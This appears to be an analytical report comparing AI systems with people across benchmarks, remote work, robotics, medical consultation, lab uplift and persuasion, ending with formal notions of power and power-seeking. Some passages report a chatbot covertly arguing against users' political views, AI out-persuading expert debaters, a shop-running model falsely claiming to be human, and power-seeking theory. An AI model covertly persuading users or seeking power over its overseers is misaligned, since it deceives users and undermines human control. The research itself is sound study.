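METR's November tasks included some that no computer can mark. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scoring an argument requires only reading text and giving a number, which is even less action than proving a theorem requires, so a lack of channels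 can't explain why the models did worse.

AI systems may perform much worse at work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimates the METR figures from a general index of model capability and because some of the work that staff give a model may be impossible for anyone. Naam responds to both objections. METR's own research also suggests a gap, since agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks are used.

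### Searching the web

Forecasting requires wide access to information but hardly any means of action. On the website Metaculus, people and bots predict real events and answer only with probabilities. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots, for the first time, and AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

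Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

The tie may partly be a ceiling effect, as in noughts and crosses. The bots' progress over the year shows that the scoring can distinguish good forecasters from poor ones, but it may no longer distinguish excellent forecasters from very good ones. The result also compares teams, and pooling ten forecasts cancels many individual mistakes, so the tie doesn't show that the best bot is as good as the best professional.

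### A screen, a mouse and a keyboard

Early AI agents did badly with software made for people. Zhu and Cai report that in the original results for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, the best agent completed less than 12.2% of the tasks and people completed 72.4%. The gap between agents and people was about as wide in the first results for WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on a later version of the test, OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Both times come from simulations of how fast the models would run.

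The 72.6% score and the human score of 72.4% come from different versions of the test, so they don't establish a tie. If the new tasks are longer, as the running times suggest, people might score lower on them too. The figures do show that the agent using the later model was faster and more accurate than the one using the earlier model, though both had the same kind of access to a computer.

Some of the early gap came from how the models saw the screen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other kinds of work, using less robust data. Models had similar horizons in mathematics and software, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, partly because of poor perception. A model that misreads a button will click in the wrong place even if it controls the mouse well.

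What a model achieves with a computer also depends on the obstacles it faces. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra starting access. The result is strong evidence of skill under those conditions, but it doesn't show how often the same models would succeed against an alert security team, or what a member of the public could get them to do with the safeguards on.

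### The same unfamiliar controls for both

Most office software favours people, because people designed it for themselves. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, avoids this by giving people and machines games that neither has seen before. The games are turn-based, take place in small, abstract worlds and come with no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. They rely only on the kind of basic knowledge that Chollet, who devised the series, proposed for such tests, and people can solve all of them. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra* that the score reflects how few actions a system takes compared with a panel of human players.

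On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the model. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. OpenAI supplied the alternative harness, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

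| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |

Both columns used the same model, games and controls. Zhu and Cai write a tested system as $S = (M, H, E, U)$, where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness, $E$ the environment and $U$ the user or institution that sets the task. Only $H$ changed here, so the differences within each row are due to the harness. The change let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next but left its action channels the same, since it could press the same buttons either way.

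Extra effort made a big difference in the standard harness, where the model had only its notes, but almost none when the model kept its reasoning. Presumably much of the effort in the standard harness went into redoing earlier reasoning. The costs fit this explanation, since at medium effort the standard run cost $48,090 and the run that kept the model's reasoning cost $19,285.

Other models show the same effect. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose from 70.3% with the standard harness to 100% with its reasoning preserved, and Gemini 4 Argon's rose from 49.8% to 97.5%. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the competition's prize for papers, similarly gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search the record with code.

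GPT-6 Astra's score came from a better model as well as the harness, so the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is too strong. In July OpenAI had made the same kind of harness change for GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one game in which GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels, though no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. But its overall score only tripled, from a low starting point (Digital Matters lists it at 7.8% with the standard harness), while GPT-6 Astra came close to 100% with the same kind of help.

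The standard harness is better for ranking models because every developer's model is tested the same way. Claude Fable 5.2 led on that harness in December with 81.2%. The harness that preserves reasoning seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and nobody would test them by erasing their memory after every move and leaving them only a notepad.

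GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This is a clear win on the test's own measure, but counting actions favours a player who thinks for a long time before each one, as a model can do by using more computation. Pressing a button takes a person almost no effort, so trying something is often quicker than working out what it will do. The median player is also a modest standard. The comparison doesn't show how the model would fare against the best human player, or against people with a reason to save actions.

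### Paid remote work

A remote worker receives files and instructions and sends back finished work, and a well-equipped AI agent can do the same. Two studies from autumn 2025 compared such agents with remote workers and produced very different results.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and completed them. Other experts in the same field then compared a model's work with the professional's, without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in a little under half of the comparisons.

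The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including work in animation, architecture and game design. The best agent, Manus, produced work that a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5% of them.

The AI systems of autumn 2025 were close to professional level on *GDPval* but far below it on the freelance projects. The freelance projects were longer and often involved specialised visual software, and the work had to be good enough to deliver, while a *GDPval* task could be a single document. Agents had computers in both studies, and the models were about the same age, so neither factor explains much of the difference in results.

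Both results are now old, and newer ones are incomplete. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no *GDPval* result for GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models in the title and four others on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's index of general capability.

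An employee is a demanding standard because employees know their organisation. METR's human testers start each task with little background, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A model could match a contractor on a week-long programming task and still disappoint an employer who expects it to know why last year's report left out a particular chart. An engineer who has looked after one village's pump for twenty years has a similar advantage over any newcomer, human or machine.

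### A robot body

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in practical settings, had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner for *Butter-Bench* (2025). The tasks were parts of bringing someone the butter, such as finding the right package and noticing that the person had moved. The best models completed 40% of the tasks on average, and people completed 95%.

The test measured planning and left out fine motor control, since many robots use a language model for planning and a separate model to produce motor commands. The models struggled most with planning routes in several steps and with understanding what people expected of them. Poor motor control therefore doesn't explain the gap. Giving a model further training in reasoning about physical situations didn't help, which is some evidence that models lack more than a little experience of this kind.

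The models in *Butter-Bench* date from 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. Zhu and Cai, whose review covers work up to August 2026, found that experiments with robots and automated laboratories had shown that such systems can work within set limits, but not that they can run reliably in the open world without supervision. Physical work adds difficulties that software doesn't have. Sensors are inaccurate, parts wear out, and testers can't reset a broken pump the way they can reset a website.

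Connections to hardware are becoming easier to build. In August 2026, Anthropic previewed its Model Hardware Standard, a common software layer that could let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable devices. Zhu and Cai describe this as wider "action coverage". They distinguish it from "policy competence", which means making better choices with the same tools, and from assurance that the system stays within its authority and can recover from mistakes.

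### Nine scales instead of one

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compares AI with people on nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels. At level 1 on the language scale, a system matches keywords, and at level 5 it can learn any language from a little data and handle humour and tone in real situations. Experts place systems on a scale by reviewing benchmarks and examples.

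The OECD's published ratings cover systems from 2024 and early 2025, the time of ChatGPT-4o. The most advanced language models were at about level 3 for language. For problem solving, they were at level 3 in their ability to work from a description in everyday words, but nearer level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle. The OECD also judged that language models seemed unable to produce work that advances human thought, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made that judgment out of date.

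On some of the scales, a system's means of action affect its level. The social interaction scale includes having a body as one of its dimensions, and one of its level 4 tasks is attracting a waiter's attention. A text-only model can't do that, even if it understands the social situation. ChatGPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO were both rated at level 2. ChatGPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems.

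This is sensible for a government that wants to know which jobs a system could do, because jobs such as nursing and waiting tables require a body. It is less helpful for judging intelligence. The separate dimensions would serve both purposes if readers look at them as well as the overall level.

### Whether the gap follows the channel

The gap between AI systems and people varies far more by task than by the width of the channel. Results at the extremes fit the idea that people do relatively better as the channel widens. AI has its most impressive successes in mathematics, which requires only text, and its worst scores in freelance projects and robotics. But models lost to people at scoring philosophical arguments, which requires only a number, and beat the median person at unfamiliar games, which require a long series of actions.

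Whether a computer can check the answer seems to matter more. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when software can recognise them. According to MIT Technology Review, as reported by Newsroom America, this training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Puzzle games also have a definite win that software can recognise, unlike animation or philosophical argument.

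Skill varies by subject even among models with similar means of action. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The most likely reason is a difference in what the developers trained each model on. Training data may also explain part of the weakness with robots, since people have written down many proofs and programs but have recorded far less about how it feels to tighten a bolt.

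The tests' different dates also distort the pattern. The mathematical results and the best puzzle scores come from the second half of 2026, whereas *Butter-Bench* and the *Remote Labor Index* come from autumn 2025. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. Progress with robots may be slower, but comparing a robot test from 2025 with a proof from December 2026 would make AI systems look worse with the wider channel even if the channel's width had no effect.

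The people that models are compared with also differ from test to test. In mathematics, models are compared with everyone who ever worked on the problem; in forecasting, with ten professionals; in ARC-AGI-3, with a median player; and in Epoch's test, with Epoch's own employees. A model could seem to fall behind as its means of action widen only because the people it is compared with know more about the job.

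To measure the effect of a wider channel alone, a tester would have to keep the model and the problem the same. At the waterworks, one model could diagnose the same set of faults from typed readings, then with a recording of the pump, then with a camera it could move, and finally with a robot arm that could open the casing. The engineer would do the same at each stage. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to this design, but it varied only the model's memory. That change alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score by between 36 and 60 points, about as much as the 55-point gap between people and the best models in *Butter-Bench*.

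## When a model can act only through people

The model at the waterworks can act only through an employee, who can do more with a spanner and a telephone than most robots can. People are a less predictable channel than machines, though, because they may misread the advice, doubt it or delay acting on it.

### The chain from advice to result

Several things have to go right between the model's answer and a working pump. The employee has to ask well, which means passing on the readings that matter, and then has to understand the answer, believe it, decide to act on it and manage the repair. One failure anywhere is enough to leave the village without water, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time when it gets a fair description of the fault, the employee acts on right advice 70% of the time, and 60% of the repairs the employee starts succeed. The chance of a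 working pump is then

$$0.95 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.40$$

An excellent adviser gets the water back on in 40% of cases. A perfect one would do so in 42%, because $1 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. If the employee were taught to use a spanner, so that 90% of repairs succeeded, the excellent adviser's result would rise to 60% without any change to the model.

When the success rates of successive steps are multiplied, each rate has to be the chance that a step works given that the earlier ones did. Someone who understands a diagnosis is more likely to believe it, so multiplying rates from separate surveys can give too low a figure. Suppose 70% of readers understand some advice and 60% believe it. The product is 42%, but if everyone who believes the advice also understands it, 60% do both.

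The employee might also have fixed the pump without any help. If employees succeed 30% of the time alone and 40% of the time with the model, the model has added ten percentage points, regardless of how often its diagnoses are right. Measuring that difference requires a comparison group without the model, which a test of the model alone doesn't include.

### What patients tell a chatbot

Researchers have studied models that act only through people most closely in medicine. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients on whether to seek care, gives the example of a user who writes only "I feel dizzy." If the user also mentions weakness on one side of the body, the right advice is to get emergency help. If the user skipped a meal and quickly recovered, brief self-care advice may be enough. The model can't tell these cases apart until the user provides the detail, either unprompted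 or in answer to a question.

People may also misunderstand the model's reply. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2006 survey in which 36% of adults had only basic health literacy or less, and points out that ambiguous advice can lead such readers to stay at home with a stroke or go to hospital with a cold.

The advice itself can also be wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose study *CARE-Bench* also cites, tested ChatGPT Health on written cases. It recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suited to care at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failure rates depend partly on how the tester phrases the questions. Neither study had human participants, so neither can show what happens when frightened people ask for help in their own words.

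Reis and colleagues found that patients who believed they were writing to a chatbot described their symptoms less well than those who believed they were writing to a physician. A model could therefore do worse than an equally skilled doctor because patients give it poorer information.

### AMIE and the doctors

AMIE is Google's experimental system for medical consultations. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with 20 primary care doctors in 149 scenarios. Trained actors played the patients and consulted both AMIE and a doctor by text chat, in random order. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialist physicians rated it higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26.

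The doctors had to consult by text chat, which was the model's usual medium but unfamiliar to them. Tu and colleagues warn that the experiment doesn't represent normal practice.

Two years later, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, gave doctors a more familiar channel. Ten doctors and a new version of AMIE held video consultations with 15 actors across 100 scenarios. The doctors could see and hear the patients but kept their own cameras off, because AMIE had no face. AMIE's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 91% of scenarios and the doctors' in 77%. When any of the top three choices counted, the figures were 98% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about nine minutes with either AMIE or a doctor.

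The doctors' unfamiliarity with consulting by text can't explain AMIE's lead in those calls, though it may explain part of its lead in 2024. The main video experiment didn't include doctors working by text, and AMIE had changed since 2024, so we can't tell from comparing the two studies how much working by text had hurt the doctors' performance. Video also had disadvantages for the doctors, who relied on questions and seldom guided patients through a physical examination. Nagda and colleagues attribute this to the habit of examining people in person.

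The same experiment also tested AMIE by text, which allows a comparison between a narrower and a wider channel with the model and the problem nearly the same. Evaluators gave AMIE 83% of the points on case-specific checklists by video and 75% by text. Most of the gain was in observing and examining the patient, while its diagnoses were about equally accurate either way. Nagda and colleagues suggest that a good question can often make up for a missed visual sign, and that scores may have been close to the ceiling on these scenarios. The actors still preferred video, partly because they could show a painful movement instead of describing it.

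On video, AMIE acted to some extent through the patient's body, asking people to press on their abdomen or hold out their arms and watching what happened. Evaluators scored it at 72% for guiding examinations and the doctors at 39%. It also made mistakes that a person in the room would probably have caught. For example, one actor moved the left knee when the problem was in the right, and AMIE didn't notice.

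Both AMIE studies tested only the early part of the chain. Actors with a prepared story are better informants than most sick people, and nobody had to believe the diagnosis or take any medicine. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE in a working clinic, where it talked to patients before urgent appointments and passed a transcript and summary to their doctors. The doctors completed 60 surveys, and in 16 of them they said they hadn't had a chance to read either document. In the other 44, they found AMIE helpful for preparing the appointment in 75% of cases, and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. The documents couldn't help doctors who hadn't read them, so AMIE changed what doctors did in about 42% of all 60 cases, by their own assessment.

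### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the last step, where a person has to do the laboratory work by hand. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time. Participants had no human guidance and could attempt each of five tasks as often as they liked.

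The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without models (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

Written tests had suggested the opposite. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, cite a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists. In their own experiment, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so accuracy itself rose by a little smaller factor.) On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet.

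Models of about the same age helped novices a great deal with written problems and much less, if at all, with laboratory work. One likely reason is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models could process photographs, but 40% of the people with access to them never uploaded any. The models also often gave wrong answers on one task that required careful design, and novices were unlikely to notice.

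The laboratory result is weaker evidence against the models than it first appears, because so few people finished that the experiment had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The evidence of a benefit was strongest for cell culture, where 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results best fit a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

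### Changing beliefs by text

Experiments on persuasion measure the middle step, where a reader decides what to believe and whether to act. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models that tried to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did, by 41% for GPT-4o. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

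*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared models with skilled human persuaders, who competed for cash prizes.

| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
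| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. That is about 34 words a minute, far slower than anyone talks. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Competitive debating is a spoken skill, so text probably held the debaters back, much as it may have held back the doctors in AMIE's first trial. The experiment compared persuasiveness in writing, which is the medium the waterworks model has, but a debate by voice might be closer.

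The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally effective, and people could hardly tell them apart. This is a problem for anyone relying on readers to filter out a model's mistakes. An employee who acts on 70% of a model's correct diagnoses may also act on 70% of its wrong ones, and replace a working motor.

Changing someone's mind doesn't reliably change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI raised the rate of signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But there was no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Supplying information changed attitudes, but there was no evidence that it changed actions. A survey of beliefs is therefore a poor substitute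 for counting how many people sign, pay or carry out a physical task.

In the last of the 2026 contests, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

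These effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Fading hardly matters if a plan needs only a single immediate act, such as replacing a bearing, but it matters a great deal if somebody has to stay convinced until the next election.

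All these participants had agreed to take part in the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a model has to wait for a relevant subject to come up. They built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

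The eight weeks of quiet argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the quiet argument and about 21 after the open conversation.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even the users who did encounter it moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument, and the sentences about basic income came to about 54 words in a typical conversation, against 212 in the open one. Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants gave their views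 immediately afterwards. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, though this group wasn't a random sample.

Users were also more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. A model that acts through people can therefore lose its channel of action if it tries too hard to persuade them.

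### Hands by arrangement

A model doesn't need to persuade people who have already agreed to do the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, which also ran the butter-fetching test. Willison, in *Project Vend*, lists some of the model's tools, which let it keep notes, search the web, message customers, and set prices. Its instructions were to buy popular products from wholesalers and make a profit, but people had to stock the shop.

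The shopkeeper was good at finding suppliers of unusual items, but it lost money and made so many mistakes that Anthropic said it wouldn't hire the model. When Anthropic published the results of a second phase that December, it recalled that employees had talked the shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss and that the shopkeeper had once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. By then the shop had newer models, better tools and branches in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the shop had become profitable, though people could still manipulate the shopkeeper and it still made legal errors. Because the models and tools changed together, we can't credit the profit to either alone.

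The main problem in the shop was the model's poor judgement, whereas much of the difficulty in the biology laboratory came from the work people had to do by hand. The tungsten cubes also show that people can influence a model through the same channel it uses to influence them, since the customers had their own aims and could use the messaging system to pursue them.

A model with a budget could also pay strangers for single errands. Payment would shorten the chain, because a courier can deliver a new bearing without believing that the old one is worn. A hired fitter would still have to understand the order and be able to carry it out. The model would also need to find out whether the fitter had done the job, and with text alone it might have only the fitter's word.

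Having more people helps, up to a point. Take the employee from the first example, who had a 42% chance of acting on right advice and completing the repair. If three such employees read the same diagnosis and acted independently, the chance that at least one of them would succeed is

$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.58^3) \approx 0.76$$

The result can't rise above 95% however many employees there are, because they all depend on the same diagnosis. A better model makes almost no difference when only one reluctant employee reads the diagnosis, but the model's accuracy becomes the main limit when many employees read it.

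### Scoring the person and the model together

Since neither the model's score nor the person's predicts how well they will do together, some researchers test the pair. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* calls such tests centaur evaluations, after chess players' term for a person and a computer playing as a team. It distinguishes existing benchmarks that testers open to teams, which are easier to set up, from tasks designed for teams from the start, which can be closer to real work.

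*CentaurBench* scores a model in two ways on seven realistic work tasks. The model does each task itself, and it also writes advice for a weaker language model, which then does the task. This weaker model is always the same, so the tester can attribute differences in its results to the advice. But it has no colleagues to consult and no other demands on its time, so the benchmark measures how useful the advice is to a cooperative reader and leaves out most of what went wrong in the clinic and the laboratory.

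Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows how little a joint score may reveal about either partner. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 0.253 and models alone scored 0.492, so the people apparently made things worse. On a test about pathogens, the teams scored 0.413 and the models alone averaged 0.411. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the teams scored 0.278 and the best model alone only 0.211. (Some participants had found a few of the exam's questions online, so that last lead is less certain.)

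Dividing the credit for a joint result requires a convention. On the pathogen test, novices scored 0.104 without models. Adding models raised the novices' score by 0.309, but adding novices raised the models' score by 0.002. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each partner scores alone and what it adds to the other's score. It gives the novices 0.053 and the models 0.360, which add up to the joint score. If the employee and the model can't do a repair separately but complete it half the time together, the rule gives each of them 0.25, even though the model only diagnoses the fault and the employee only does the physical work.

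A tester can't assume that the model or the person would contribute the same share with a new partner. A model that gives short, technical answers might be the best choice for the engineer and the worst for the employee. To separate the model's contribution from the person's, a tester has to pair several people with several models and see which differences persist across the pairings.

### Experts, practised users and newer models

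Most of the people in the biology experiments were novices, and experts might get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and they cite successful collaborations between AI systems and trained scientists. Among their participants, earlier biology experience made no clear difference to how much the models helped with cell culture, but this is weak evidence about experts because none of the participants had much experience.

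An expert can also make the results worse. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and an expert corrects half of its mistakes but overrules one right answer in ten. The pair is right $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 86\%$ of the time, less often than the model alone. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Experts have better reasons than novices for disagreeing with a model, but whether their disagreement helps depends on how often they are right.

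Practice might also help, although the evidence is limited. The laboratory participants had four hours of training in using models, and those who used them more did no better at cell culture. But people who use a model more don't necessarily use it more skillfully, and some may ask more questions because they are stuck.

The models in both biology experiments date from mid-2025, and current ones would certainly give better answers. That alone might not change the laboratory result much, because the result also depends on the human steps in the chain. Newer systems could make a larger difference by improving those steps, for example by asking for the missing reading or watching the work through a camera. AMIE's guided examinations are early evidence that this is possible, but the ability was still limited in August 2026. In automated tests, AMIE scored only 24% on tremors and 3% on nystagmus,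 a rapid flickering of the eyes. A model supervising an employee's first attempt at fitting a bearing would have to notice movements just as small.

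## How intelligence relates to power

A model that relies on an employee to carry out a repair might learn to supervise the job perfectly and still get nothing done if the employee refuses to do the work. Some people think a sufficiently intelligent model would become more powerful than people anyway, while others think intelligence matters much less than money, trust and official position. They disagree partly because "power" has several meanings.

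### Power to act, power over others and relative power

So far, power has meant the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, such as the waterworks manager's ability to send the employee out to the pump at midnight. Relative power is how far one agent can get its way when another agent wants something else and can also act.

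An agent can have one of these kinds of power without the others. A hermit on a well-stocked farm can do a great deal but has power over nobody. A kidnapper has power over a hostage but may be unable to leave the building. Two rival pump suppliers may both be rich enough to do almost anything they like but unable to win a contract that the other is determined to get.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* takes everyday talk of power to mean the "ability to achieve goals in general". Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned that idea into a formula. They describe the world as a set of states that an agent moves between, and a goal as a reward for each state. Power is then the best result an agent could achieve, averaged over many goals:

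$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

where

- $s$ is the present state;
- $R$ is a goal, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over goals drawn from some chosen distribution;
- $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward that any behaviour could be expected to collect from $s$ onwards under that goal;
- $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less;
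- $R(s)$ is the reward for the present state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front turns the remaining total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one state has an expected reward of 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in either, it can pick the better one, which raises its expected reward to 2/3. With $n$ such states, the expected reward is $n/(n+1)$. An agent that chooses at random has an expected reward of 1/2 however many states there are.

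| Available states | Perfect choice | Random choice | Gain from choosing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

An option adds less to an agent's power if the agent can use it only some of the time. If the pump can run at a second setting for an hour but must then spend an hour at the first, a patient agent's power is about 0.58, between the values for one option and two.

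Turner and colleagues assume perfect choice, so their measure, like empowerment, describes an agent's position rather than its skill. Comparing perfect choice with the column for random choice shows how much intelligence adds. It adds nothing when there is only one option, and more as the options multiply. Extra options, in turn, don't help an agent that can't tell which ones are better.

The result also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal considered is that the pump stays broken, an agent stuck with a broken pump has as much power as any agent could have. Turner and colleagues accept this, but prove that when one position offers a copy of every option in another, plus more, it has at least as much power under most distributions of goals. This holds because swapping the rewards of the matching states turns any distribution that favours the position with fewer options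 into one that favours the position with more.

### A reader who can refuse

Suppose the model can act only through the manager, who reads its proposals and can refuse any of them. An experimenter gives the model ten goals, one at a time. The manager is happy with eight of them, such as reducing leaks, and opposes two, such as turning the water off at weekends. When the manager carries out one of the model's plans, it works 95% of the time. An operator with the keys to the control room succeeds 76% of the time at each of the ten goals, whether or not the manager approves.

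| | Goals the manager accepts (8) | Goals the manager opposes (2) | Average over all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, through the manager | 95% | 0% | 76% |
| Operator with the keys | 76% | 76% | 76% |

An AI model and a human can have equal power on average across goals even if the model achieves only the goals that nobody opposes. In that case, the model has no power relative to the human. Any measure that averages over goals can hide this difference, so a comparison should report results for conflicting goals separately.

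The manager can block the model, which can only offer or withhold help. But a manager who rejects all the model's plans has to work without its advice, and the pump may stay broken for longer.

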